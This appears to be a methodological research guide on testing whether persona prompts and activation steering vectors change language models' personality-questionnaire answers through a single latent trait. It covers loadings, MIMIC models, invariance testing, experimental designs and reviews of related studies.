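The last figure is rough, because the χ² distribution is a poor approximation in such small samples. Still, rewording two items to be reverse-keyed clearly does more than adding thousands of respondents. Before collecting data, a researcher can make the same calculation for the direct effects that seem most likely.

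Very large samples have the opposite problem. Even pattern A would fail the test at about 10,200 respondents per condition if its shifts were the exact population values.

It is sensible to decide in advance how large a departure would matter. For example, the researcher could set a margin of 10% of an item's predicted shift, then check whether the confidence interval for each departure lies inside it. The largest departure in pattern A is about 5%. Okada and colleagues use a similar rule for desirability, treating a standardised shift of up to 0.2 as negligible.

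Profiles that share a background description also count for less than independent respondents. Didenko and colleagues cite a standard formula from survey statistics, the design effect, for answers that come in clusters:

1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per cluster and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. The effective sample size is the nominal size divided by the design effect. With 25 profiles per biography, as in Serapio-García and colleagues' study, and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect would be 13, and their 1,250 profiles would be equivalent to about 96 independent respondents.

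### From a pattern to the next check

Each pattern below has more than one possible cause.

| Observed pattern | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts are proportional to clearly different loadings | The trait moved; the language model adjusted answers by relevance; the loadings came from pooled conditions | Add relevance to the regression, with items whose relevance and loading differ; estimate the loadings within conditions |
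| Shifts are equal and so are the loadings | The trait moved; agreement rose | Add reverse-keyed items and items with low loadings |
| Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items both rise | Agreement rose, with or without the trait | Add an agreement factor and see how much trait shift remains |
| Several traits move in the desirable direction | Desirable answering; a flattering persona that describes several traits | Use pairs matched on desirability |
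| Items with high control averages shift too little | The scale's upper end | Use a milder manipulation and a model for ordered answers |
| Items from one facet shift more than the rest | The manipulation moved that facet; it directly affected several similar items | Test proportionality within the facet, with newly written items |
| One or two items stand out | Direct effects; unsuitable anchors | Fit a MIMIC model with several sets of anchors |
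| The test fails but every departure is small | A very large sample; errors that correlate slightly; clustered answers treated as independent | Compare the departures with a margin set in advance; bootstrap whole descriptions |

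## Using persona prompts as the manipulation

Persona prompts are easy to vary, so a researcher can write several very different prompts that should all raise the same trait. If the trait mediates their effects, every prompt should shift each item in proportion to its loading on that trait. The procedure below tests this for extraversion in one language model, using a 60-item Big Five questionnaire with 12 items per trait.

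### Writing the personas

Each level of extraversion needs personas of at least three kinds. A list of adjectives names the trait directly ("You are outgoing and sociable"). A biography implies it through a person's circumstances, such as working as a tour guide and sharing a house with five friends. An account of past behaviour describes particular occasions, such as giving an unplanned speech at a colleague's wedding. Personas can also be built from interviews, as *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) does to simulate personality data.

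Two versions of each kind of persona are worth writing, because a single text may have effects of its own. With a moderately high and a moderately low level, this makes 12 personas. A pilot with separate background descriptions can measure how strong the personas are. A shift of about one standard deviation of the trait is a sensible target, since stronger personas push answers to the ends of the scale.

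The study also needs a control condition without a persona. Ideally, it would also have a placebo condition that uses a text of similar length on a topic unrelated to extraversion, such as favourite foods. If the placebo shifts the extraversion items too, some of the personas' effects may come from adding any text. A prompt for an average level of the trait is a poor substitute. The middle level used by Serapio-García and colleagues describes a person as neither one adjective nor its opposite, so it still contains all the adjectives and probably pulls answers towards the midpoint.

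### Crossing the personas with backgrounds

Every background description should appear in every condition. With 200 descriptions, 14 conditions, 60 items and one item per prompt, this takes 168,000 prompts for each wording of the instructions.

Without any background, a language model may hardly vary its answers. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave Llama 3.1 70B a six-item scale with no information about the respondent. It chose the midpoint 60% of the time and never used two of the five options. When the prompt contained one real person's answers to a Big Five questionnaire, the model used nearly the full range, as people do. Raising the temperature did not help as much. Real survey answers can therefore serve as backgrounds, but for this test they should come from a questionnaire on other subjects so that they don't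 repeat the extraversion items.

If the backgrounds used to estimate the loadings describe jobs and habits, a biographical persona resembles them, so passing the test with adjectives would be more surprising than passing it with a biography.

A persona can also override the backgrounds. *Plausible but Not Valid* cites an argument that prompts naming a single attribute reduce simulated people to a few generic personas. The researcher can check this by correlating the same backgrounds' scores with and without the persona. If the correlation is near zero, the persona has replaced the simulated people instead of making them more extraverted.

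### Keeping item words out of the prompt

Serapio-García and colleagues' extraversion prompts include the adjective "talkative", which also appears in the 44-item Big Five Inventory, in the item "I see myself as someone who is talkative". A language model could agree with such an item just by repeating its prompt. Serapio-García and colleagues measured the effects of their prompts with a different questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO.

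Lee and Wang measure the overlap between two items by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two. "I make friends easily" and "I make new friends quickly" share three of their six distinct words, so their overlap is 0.5. This measure misses synonyms such as "chatty" and "talkative", so the researcher should remove those by hand.

Rewording the items can also help. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) reworded every item of the Big Five Inventory, for example replacing "is talkative" with "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say", and gave both versions to eight open models. An item's trait explained 49% of the variation in item scores on the original items and 24% on the reworded ones. For a questionnaire about values, the drop was smaller, from 53%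 to 43%, and not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Obvious trait words therefore seem to account for some of the consistency in language models' questionnaire answers.

A researcher can measure the effect of one word by deleting it from the prompt. In the five-item example, deleting "talkative" might change the result from pattern B to pattern A, which would lower the shift of item five from 1.20 to 0.41 and leave the other four shifts unchanged.

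### Running the tests

1. Fit the factor model in the control condition and estimate the loadings there. If the 12 extraversion items don't share a factor across the backgrounds, stop and choose better items.

2. Check that each persona changes the average answer. If it doesn't, there are no shifts to compare with the loadings.

3. Run the loading-based test on each persona separately, then the loading-free test across the three kinds. For 12 items and four conditions (the control and one persona of each kind), the loading-free test has (12 − 1)(4 − 2) = 22 degrees of freedom. Get the p-values by bootstrapping whole descriptions.

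4. Fit a MIMIC model to find out which items have direct effects, with anchors chosen in advance and an agreement factor to catch changes in response style.

5. Test whether the loadings, intercepts and residual variances are equal with and without the persona, using the version of the multi-group model for paired answers.

6. Repeat the analysis on items that played no part in the earlier steps.

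In the last step, the researcher keeps the earlier estimate of the trait shift and multiplies it by each new item's loading in the control condition to predict that item's shift. Suppose the trait shift is 1.0 and three new items have loadings of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If the items shift by 0.66, 0.53 and 0.31, the predictions are wrong by 0.03 on average. Predicting a shift of 0.60 for every new item, the average shift of the old items, would give an average error of 0.14. The loadings are useful only if they predict the shifts better than this average does.

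New items are a stricter test because the researcher has already chosen the anchors and direct effects. Some of the new items should not be obviously about extraversion.

### What each outcome would show

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three kinds pass, and the loadings predict the shifts of new items | The personas act through one trait, or the language model adjusts each answer by its relevance to that trait |
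| Only the adjectives fail, on items close to their wording | The trait moved, and the adjectives also had direct effects |
| All three kinds fail the loading-based test with the same profile of shifts | The estimated loadings are wrong, or the personas share a side effect such as more agreement |
| All three kinds fail with different profiles | Each persona moves different narrow traits or acts on single items |
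| The personas pass on the original items and fail on new ones | The first analysis fitted chance features of its items, or the persona doesn't affect extraversion in general |
| A persona hardly changes the average answer | The manipulation was too weak, so the test says little about mediation |

The second result would still be useful to someone who only wants more extraverted simulated respondents. They could replace the adjectives with the biographies, or keep the adjectives and drop the affected items.

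If the three kinds of prompt produce different profiles, the next step is to test each facet separately. For example, a tour guide's biography might raise sociability most, while the wedding speech might raise assertiveness.

### Personas that change several traits

Most descriptions of a person convey more than one trait. Zhang and Ma note that telling a language model that somebody is 65 years old may also suggest retirement, poorer health and a different income. Random assignment keeps such background features equal between conditions in an experiment with people, but a persona prompt can change them because the model fills in whatever usually accompanies the description.

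A prompt written for one trait can also affect others. Serapio-García and colleagues used prompts to change one Big Five trait at a time in Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, an older Google model. Its openness scores stayed near 3 when the prompts targeted other traits. Its conscientiousness and neuroticism scores fluctuated more, though less than when the prompts targeted them. A flattering persona can raise all the desirable traits at once, as happens when people are told to fake a good impression.

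A one-trait test can then fail even though traits mediate the whole effect. Suppose that "I take charge" loads 0.5 on extraversion and −0.3 on agreeableness, and that another item loads 0.5 on extraversion alone. A persona of a pushy salesperson raises extraversion by one unit and lowers agreeableness by one. The second item shifts by 0.5, but "I take charge" shifts by

0.5 × 1 + (−0.3) × (−1) = 0.8

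If the model included only extraversion, the extra 0.3 would appear as a direct effect. Adding agreeableness accounts for all of it, provided that the questionnaire includes enough agreeableness items to estimate the shift in that trait.

With 60 items and one persona, a model with all Big Five traits explains 60 item shifts with five trait shifts, leaving 55 degrees of freedom. The researcher should estimate all the loadings in the control condition, including each item's loadings on traits it wasn't written to measure. The traits may correlate in that condition, but the persona doesn't have to move them together in the same way.

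*Measure what Matters* (2025) applied a model of this kind to persona data. It used an item response model with the six traits of the HEXACO, an alternative to the Big Five, to analyse how personas responded to described situations. The estimated traits varied over several standard deviations between personas. However, estimating traits from answers does not by itself test for direct effects, because a model that omits them attributes everything systematic in the answers to the six traits.

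A factorial design helps separate the prompted traits. In a second experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues used every combination of extremely high and extremely low levels of the five traits, which gave 32 personas. Comparing the 16 high-extraversion personas with the 16 low-extraversion ones balances the instructions about the other four traits. Milder levels would suit the mediation test better.

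A prompt's effect on one trait can also depend on whether it sets other traits. The smallest Flan-PaLM model's median agreeableness rose by 1.75 points between the lowest and highest prompts when they mentioned only agreeableness, but by 0.64 when they also set the other traits. Adding up the effects of single-trait prompts may therefore poorly predict the effect of a complete persona.

### Why reliable trait scores don't test mediation

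Serapio-García and colleagues ran some of the most thorough experiments on persona prompts. They tried to change the traits of twelve models, and in eleven of them the prompted level and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Their measurements were also highly reliable and valid. For GPT-4o, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.95 and 0.97 for the five traits, and scores on the two Big Five questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average.

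None of these figures tests whether a trait mediated the effect of the prompts. The researchers used profiles without the trait adjectives to calculate alpha and the correlation between questionnaires, so these two figures describe the respondents before the manipulation. The rank correlations involve the manipulation, but they use total scores. If a prompt produced pattern B at nine increasing strengths, the total score would rise each time and the rank correlation would be 1.

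Calculating reliability across the persona conditions wouldn't help, because direct effects can raise it. For k items, Cronbach's alpha is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

In the five-item example, with item variances of 1, alpha is 0.73 within each condition. If a prompt added three points directly to every item for half of the respondents, alpha for the combined sample would rise to 0.95, even though the trait hadn't changed.

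Serapio-García and colleagues considered factor analysis unsuitable as a validity check because they weren't constructing a new test and thought that reusing the same biographies with different instructions didn't create enough random variation between individuals. They also argued that the factor structure didn't need checking if the average scores were reliable and valid. That argument doesn't apply to mediation, but their point about the biographies is a good reason to use more of them.

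The paper's exploratory factor analysis gives a reason for caution about extraversion in particular. In GPT-4o, a little over 72% of the IPIP-NEO items loaded on the expected trait. The factor scores correlated with the ordinary scale scores at 0.90 for openness, but at only 0.41 for extraversion. So although GPT-4o's extraversion score rose a lot under the prompts, that score may not closely follow one factor.

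### Proficiency prompts and reading items

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to testing proportionality, though for reading ability instead of a personality trait. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, they gave 42 language models 793 multiple-choice questions from Cambridge English reading tests. The models answered both without a persona and as test-takers of low, medium and high proficiency.

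Each question came with its discrimination among human students, which is the correlation between answering it correctly and the total test score, and is closely related to a loading. If the prompts changed a single reading ability and the human discrimination values applied to language models, the prompts should generally have affected the most discriminating questions most. But a question's sensitivity to the prompts was unrelated to its human discrimination (ρ = −0.039, 95% CI −0.113 to 0.039).

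The prompts barely affected the answers, so noise could explain this apparent failure of proportionality. On average, accuracy was only 0.56 percentage points higher under the high-proficiency prompt than under the low-proficiency one, or about four more correct answers out of 793. The three prompts produced the expected order of accuracy in 8 of the 42 models, compared with about 7 expected by chance. When average ability hardly changes, full mediation predicts tiny shifts on every question, and noise can easily hide their ratios.

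The models' four sets of answers also didn't resemble those of students with different abilities. The researchers estimated each question's discrimination from the four prompt conditions of one model, and these estimates had an average correlation of −0.006 with the human values. Estimates based on differences between the 42 models, without any persona, had a correlation of 0.210. The prompts were deliberately short and didn't describe the mistakes that weaker readers make. More detailed prompts might lower accuracy further, but they could also directly affect the questions that invite those mistakes.

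### Questionnaire answers and realistic responses

A persona that changes a general trait should also change behaviour outside the questionnaire. Song and colleagues tested this for values, such as benevolence and the desire for power. They gave seven open models eight demographic personas, including young, old, left-wing and right-wing ones. Each model completed two established values questionnaires. The researchers also measured how likely each model was to write each of 520 responses to real requests for advice or conversation. People had rated which values each response expressed.

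They then used cosine similarity to compare the changes in the ten values with differences between the same groups in a large European survey. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of changes have the same pattern, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | 21-item questionnaire | Realistic responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
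| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Average of all eight personas | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

The personas changed the probabilities of realistic responses, but these changes had no consistent relation to the human differences. On the questionnaires, the changes usually followed the human pattern but were more than three times as large as in humans, relative to the spread between values.

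These results are evidence against the idea that a demographic persona changes one set of values that governs both questionnaire answers and advice. The model may instead recognise what a questionnaire item measures and answer according to a stereotype of the group. In Song and colleagues' tests, language models could usually identify which trait or value a questionnaire item measured, but could almost never do so for the realistic responses.

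This evidence is less direct than a test of item shifts. The human differences show how realistic personas should change the responses, but full mediation only requires the shifts to be proportional to the model's own loadings. Also, a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a persona may change a long response more than a short one for reasons unrelated to values. A better test would first use many background descriptions, without the persona, to estimate how strongly each response depends on a value. It would then check whether the persona shifts the responses in proportion to those estimates.

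### Factor models across persona conditions

No published study appears to have fitted a MIMIC model across persona conditions, or a multi-group factor model with a trait persona as the manipulation. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* considered a multi-group analysis in 2023 but didn't run it, because no human personality model fitted any language model's answers acceptably.

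Zhang and Ma tested "digital twins", language models that answer as particular real people, by comparing them with those people. In their main personality study, the twins' and people's loadings were never equal, but the items sometimes formed the same five groups. This happened with Gemma-4-31B-it whatever information the prompt contained, but with Qwen 3.5 Plus under only one type of prompt. Within most of the models, the five groups also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the information about the person. This is encouraging for the configural step of an invariance test, but it doesn't show whether a persona shifts the items in proportion to their loadings, because that depends on the intercepts.

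The closest study to the missing one compares simulated men and women. For *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answer four questionnaires as about 300 people of specified ages and genders. Three of the studies also specified ethnicity. They then fitted multi-group factor models to the men's and women's answers. Gender was part of the prompt, so it can count as a manipulation, and requiring equal intercepts across the two groups tests whether the scale's factors account for gender's effects on the items.

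| Questionnaire | Items | Rise in χ² from equal intercepts | Fall in CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing climate change | 15 | 219 (11 degrees of freedom) | about 0.18 |
| Confidence with technology | 25 | 273 (19 degrees of freedom) | 0.021 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | 9 | 7 (6 degrees of freedom) | 0.001 |
| Anxiety about AI | 13 | 19 (8 degrees of freedom) | 0.003 |

The paper's abstract reports full invariance across gender, but the assumption of equal intercepts clearly failed on the climate questionnaire, and CFI fell by more than the paper's own limit of 0.010 on the technology questionnaire. The climate result is hard to interpret because the factor model fitted badly even without equality constraints. The model fitted the technology questionnaire well, so that result is better evidence that the word "man" or "woman" affected some items beyond any shift in the factors.

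The two questionnaires about AI passed under the CFI rule. Cipriani and colleagues had built both by factor-analysing GPT-4o mini's simulated answers, and this may have removed items that behaved unusually. The questionnaires would also pass if the gender label hardly affected the answers.

Apart from gender, the simulated people differed only in age and sometimes ethnicity, so much of the remaining variation probably came from random sampling. All the items were also in one prompt. As with repeated runs of one model, the loadings may therefore be a poor measure of how the simulated people differ.

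Serapio-García and colleagues' public data could be a starting point for a test with trait personas. They gave the IPIP-NEO to the same models, using the same 50 biographies, with and without trait adjectives. A researcher could estimate the loadings from the answers without adjectives, using the same prompt format as the experiment with adjectives, and compare them with the shifts under the mildest extraversion prompt. The loading-free test would have little value because all the personas are adjective lists. Fifty biographies would give imprecise loadings, but the loading-based test could still reveal large direct effects, especially on the items closest to the adjectives.

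## Using steering vectors as the manipulation

Unlike a persona prompt, a steering vector leaves the instructions, background description, item and answer options identical in both conditions. Its strength can be set to any value, including a negative one. The researcher chooses the layer and the tokens (words or pieces of words) that receive the vector, and so knows where the manipulation enters the network.

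### How to make a trait vector

Most methods start from texts that differ in the trait. For each Big Five trait, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) used 200 pairs of sentences, one expressing the high end of the trait and one the low end, with the same length, topic and sentence structure. The model reads every sentence while the researcher records the activations at one layer. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

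r = mean(h | high) − mean(h | low)

Steering vectors can also be built from characters instead of sentences. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked over 2,100 fictional characters by questionnaire score. They had a model answer open questions as each of the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's.

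The alternative is regression. Frising and Balcells gave Llama 3.3 70B a description of each of their 406 characters, followed by ten everyday questions, and recorded the activations. They then fitted

s = w·a + b

where s is a trait score and a is the average activation of the characters with that score. The weights w are the direction.

The two methods can give different vectors, because the direction that best predicts a trait may not be the direction in which high and low scorers differ on average. Suppose extraverts average one unit higher than introverts on one activation and the same on a second, and the noise in the two activations has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The mean difference is (1, 0), but the best predictor is proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting the second activation cancels part of the noise in the first. Adding this predictor to the activations would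 also lower the second one, even though extraverts and introverts do not differ on it.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested whether the directions that best predict a concept also steer it best, using truthfulness and sentiment in three models. It compared a series of directions running from a strong predictor to the mean difference, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for prediction. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that trained predictors rely partly on directions that have little effect on the output. Restricting the predictors to directions with large effects improved steering, often to about the level of the mean difference. The mean difference is therefore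 the better default for a mediation test, with a regression vector as a second manipulation.

### Why the vector is not the latent trait

In the path diagrams, a steering vector is the manipulation T. It is one fixed list of numbers, whereas the latent trait differs between respondents. How far a respondent's activations lie along the vector might measure the trait, but that is a separate hypothesis.

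A linear approximation shows how a vector can produce direct effects. Let gᵢ list how much item i's expected answer changes when each activation rises by one unit. Adding the vector r at strength α shifts the item by

Δᵢ = α gᵢ·r

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. Suppose that respondents who differ by one unit on the trait have activations that differ by v, and that the trait affects the answers only through these activations. The item's loading is then λᵢ = gᵢ·v. If the vector consists of v plus something else, w, the item shift is

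Δᵢ = αλᵢ + α gᵢ·w

This is the MIMIC equation, with a trait shift of α and a direct effect of α gᵢ·w. The extra part w could come from the topic or style of the training sentences, or from the answer words.

Some extra parts have no effect on any answer, which makes the vector ambiguous. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves under the same kind of approximation that infinitely many vectors produce the same outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath also added random perpendicular directions to the vectors for five attributes in two models, which changed the outputs by only 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations on average. Vectors from two extraction methods had similar effects even when they pointed in partly opposite directions, although this might also mean that neither steered very much. So if a vector passes the mediation test,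 many others would too, and the researcher hasn't found the one place where the model stores extraversion.

You can't tell which trait a vector moves from its name. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) describes five vectors, for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. All five mainly changed whether the model acted on its own or asked the user. The predictors behind the tool-use and risk vectors were about equally accurate (R² of 0.792 and 0.795), but the tool-use vector made the model use more tools, while the risk vector only suppressed its usual behaviour.

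### Steering a model that already has a background

Frising and Balcells found that their directions predicted personality better than they steered it. The directions cleanly separated adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait, even though those adjectives weren't used to fit them. On a task of choosing between outgoing and withdrawn statements, the direction from activations averaged over the whole prompt steered most reliably, while one from the last token alone didn't steer reliably. Five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire that had supplied the trait scores, so the task only partly tested the directions on new material. Steering produced little change in open-ended answers.

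Their most important result for a mediation test is that steering had no visible effect at any strength once the prompt described an outgoing character. If the background descriptions in the test also cancel the vector's effect, there will be no shifts in item responses to compare with the items' loadings.

This may not happen with every design. The characters' descriptions were explanations of their own questionnaire answers, so they expressed personality very directly. Descriptions of jobs or habits should leave the vector more room to change the answers. Choosing five statements out of ten is also a coarse measure that could miss a small change in the answer probabilities. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) reports that a personality prompt combined with a vector worked better than either alone in 13 of 14 models, though the prompt and the vector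 pushed in the same direction. A pilot should settle whether the planned design has this problem before the main experiment.

Yap found that the autonomy vector had a clear effect when it was added only while the model read the prompt, but almost no effect when it was added only while the model wrote. A researcher could therefore add the vector to the background description and stop before the item begins. The vector could then affect the answers only through what the model carries forward from the description, so it would be less likely to push the model directly towards one answer option.

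### Inventories and described situations

Blas and colleagues compared six kinds of steering vector for each Big Five trait. They built all six from the same 1,000 first-person statements, such as "I like to see the best in others". Half the statements expressed the trait and half expressed its opposite. For one kind, the model made each statement in reply to "Tell me about yourself", and the researchers took the mean difference in activations between the two halves. The other five kinds used activations from the model's Yes or No answer to whether each statement described it.

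The steered models answered a 120-item inventory and responded to a set of situations that ended with an open question. The vector based on whole statements had the strongest effect in 89.5% of cases for the situations, but in only 47.3% for the inventory (ties counted as wins). Part of this gap may come from the scoring. In this comparison, a classifier trained on the same 1,000 statements rated the situational answers, which probably favoured vectors that reproduce the statements' style.

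The Yes/No vectors are a poor choice for a mediation test. Classifiers could perfectly separate the two groups of Yes/No activations in every case, compared with 0.6% of cases for the statement activations. Blas and colleagues attribute this to the meaning of the words "Yes" and "No". A vector that contains this meaning could raise agreement with every item, including the reverse-keyed ones.

If one trait governed both kinds of answer, settings that strongly changed the situational answers should usually have changed the inventory answers too. The situational effects generally peaked in the middle layers, but the inventory answers showed no consistent pattern. This is only weak evidence against a common trait, because the model always answered inventory items with the single most probable letter. Many shifts in the underlying probabilities would not have changed the recorded answer.

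Their results on steering strength are more encouraging. In 89% of 130 cases, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variation in the target trait's situational score as the strength rose from zero to its best value. The proportionality test assumes such linearity for single items as well as averages. The other traits' scores often changed too, so a test of one trait would need items for all five.

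### Self-ratings and random directions

A steering vector can change a model's rating of a state without being specific to that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They made the vectors from answers to neutral questions under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad. During conversations, they asked each model to rate its state from 0 to 9 and recorded the expected value of the answer.

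Steering moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The average difference between negative and positive steering was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. In two small models, the researchers also tried 20 random directions of the same length. Only four of the eight trait effects were larger than the effect of every random direction.

Without steering, the vector for the state being rated predicted the rating better than any other state's vector in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Asking the question also changed the activations along the vector by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and an unrelated question about the length of the last answer changed them just as much. A researcher therefore can't measure a respondent's position along the vector before asking an item and assume that the same value determines the answer.

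Each state had only one rating item, so there are no loadings, and these results can neither support nor contradict full mediation.

### Cross-scale personas

*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) comes closest to combining steering with a suitable set of respondents. It used the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires, with 114 items and 16 subscales in total. The models were given one student's answers to one questionnaire and had to predict that student's answers to the other six. This was repeated with each of the seven questionnaires in the prompt. The 14 models tested were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

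The larger models reproduced the human pattern of correlations between subscales, but with stronger correlations. For the instruction-tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the pattern agreed with the human one at 0.81, and the correlations were about 1.5 times as strong as in humans.

For the steering experiment, Hsu and colleagues fitted one regression direction per subscale to the activations for the 272 students. They added each direction at the last token of the prompt, at seven strengths from −2 to 2, and measured how much the expected answer to each item rose per unit of strength. Averaging over the items of each subscale gave a 16 × 16 matrix of effects, with a row for each vector and a column for each subscale. They subtracted the row and column averages because some vectors shift every subscale and some subscales respond to every vector. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama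 model, the remaining pattern correlated at 0.28 (p = 0.009) with the human correlations between subscales. A second run, with mean-difference vectors for nine of the subscales, gave a correlation of 0.14 (p = 0.216).

Hsu and colleagues call the steering exploratory and state that it doesn't demonstrate mediation. A much higher correlation wouldn't have demonstrated it either, and the low correlations aren't evidence against it, because human correlations describe which traits occur together across people, not what happens to one trait when something changes another. For example, a vector that moved only loneliness could leave extraversion unchanged even though lonely people tend to be less extraverted. The proportionality test also can't be run on the subscale averages, because they hide the shifts of single items.

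### A trait or a threshold

Steering may change how readily a model gives an answer rather than the quantity it is judging. Signal-detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity is how well the answers distinguish strong evidence from weak, and the criterion is how much evidence is required for a Yes.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied this to decisions about when to act. They wrote 1,880 questions about whether a tool would help in a situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and used a fixed rule to calculate the strength of the evidence in each. They derived a steering vector from a model's own Yes and No answers, then tested it on different examples, in which the model has to decide whether to call a software tool. The vector raised one Mistral model's rate of calling the tool from 37% to 55% and lowered its accuracy by three percentage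 points. This made the model more willing to act without improving its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell when it should act. Sensitivity stayed stable partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that roughly preserved it. Eleven of sixteen models became significantly readier to act, but only four of those also passed two further checks: the vector clearly outperformed random directions, and it kept most of its effect after the researchers removed directions for refusal, flattery and engagement.

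They separated the evidence threshold, τ, from a bias toward answering No, b, by also asking reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where No means that the model should act. The original wording gives τ + b, and the reversed wording, after recoding, gives τ − b. If the measured values were 3.5 and −2.5, τ would be 0.5 and b would be 3.0. Four of the 16 models tested this way looked cautious mainly because of the bias toward No.

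On a personality questionnaire, a vector could likewise make a model agree with everything, or lower its standard for calling a person outgoing. The next table compares both effects with a true trait shift. The items have the same loadings as in the five-item example, but two are now reverse-keyed.

| Loading | Trait rises by one unit | More agreement | Lower standard for "outgoing" |
|---|---|---|---|
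| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −0.7 | −0.70 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | −0.50 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Reverse-keyed items reveal the increase in agreement but not the lower standard, because the lower standard moves every item in the same direction as a trait shift would. As with pattern C, only differences in the size of the loadings can reveal it.

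### Designing the experiment

1. Extract the vector from material unlike the test. Stories or dialogues about outgoing and withdrawn people are better than first-person statements, which resemble questionnaire items. The material shouldn't contain ratings, answer letters or the words "Yes" and "No".

2. Add random vectors and vectors for other traits. If the trait vector were no better than a random one, it would still have a 1 in 21 chance of beating 20 of them. Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disturbance, so it is fairer to match the vectors on how much they change the model's predictions on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did. It also helps to strengthen some random vectors until they move the average answer as far as the trait vector does. If their item shifts are proportional to the loadings too, then a pass for the trait vector is weak evidence, because any disturbance might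 produce it.

3. Choose the strengths in a pilot with separate background descriptions. Zai and colleagues discarded any strength at which the model completed fewer than 80% of its tasks. Fluent output isn't enough, however, because answers near the end of the scale can't move much further. One of their models scored 89.5 out of 100 on introverted feeling without steering. Steering could raise this only to 91.2, but could lower it to 69.1. With such a scale, negative strengths are more informative.

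4. Record the probability of every answer option for every item, background and strength, along with the total probability of giving a valid answer. A fall in this total is an early sign that the vector is disrupting the model.

5. Use vectors from different sources, because several strengths of one vector count as a single manipulation in the loading-free test.

Different training prompts may not provide enough variety for the fifth step. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made vectors for 36 behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors for each behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and the prompt types tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Two such vectors might differ only in parts that don't affect the answers, which would make them the same manipulation for this test. A better set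 would include a vector from dialogues, a regression vector from character scores and a biographical persona prompt. The researcher can check that these manipulations differ by comparing their effects on the other four traits. If those effects differ while the extraversion items keep shifting in the same ratios, that is good evidence for a common trait.

Braun also describes earlier findings that a vector with a positive average effect can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some examples. So in a questionnaire experiment, the researcher should look at the shift for each background as well as the average.

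The analysis is otherwise the same as for persona prompts.

### Data for a first test

None of these studies compared item shifts under steering with the items' loadings, but some of their materials would make this fairly easy.

| Study | Useful for the test | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 272 backgrounds, 114 items, steering code | Item shifts compared with loadings from the same backgrounds |
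| Frising and Balcells | Answers of 406 characters to 50 items | Item shifts for the same characters |
| Blas and colleagues | Vectors and 120 items in 14 models | Backgrounds, so there are no loadings |
| Martorell and Bianchi | Random directions as controls | Several items per state |

The best candidate is the project by Hsu and colleagues, whose public repository contains the code, the questionnaires and the students' answers to each item. Their loneliness scale has 20 items, nine of them reverse-keyed. A researcher could use the students' answers to the empathy questionnaire as backgrounds. They would first collect the model's expected answers to the loneliness items without steering to get the loadings, then repeat all the prompts with the loneliness vector at one small positive and one small negative strength. The three conditions take 272 × 20 × 3 = 16,320 prompts, a modest number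 for an 8-billion-parameter model. The researcher could then run the loading-based test, with p-values from bootstrapping whole students.

Hsu and colleagues fitted the regression vectors to all 272 students, so the researcher should refit them on half of the students and run the test on the other half. The mean-difference vectors come from prompts that list the questionnaire items, so it would be useful to add a vector from stories about lonely people. The seven questionnaires include the Satisfaction with Life Scale, for which VanderWeele and Vansteelandt rejected the structural model in people. Repeating the test on that scale would show whether the item about living one's life over is an exception in a language model too.

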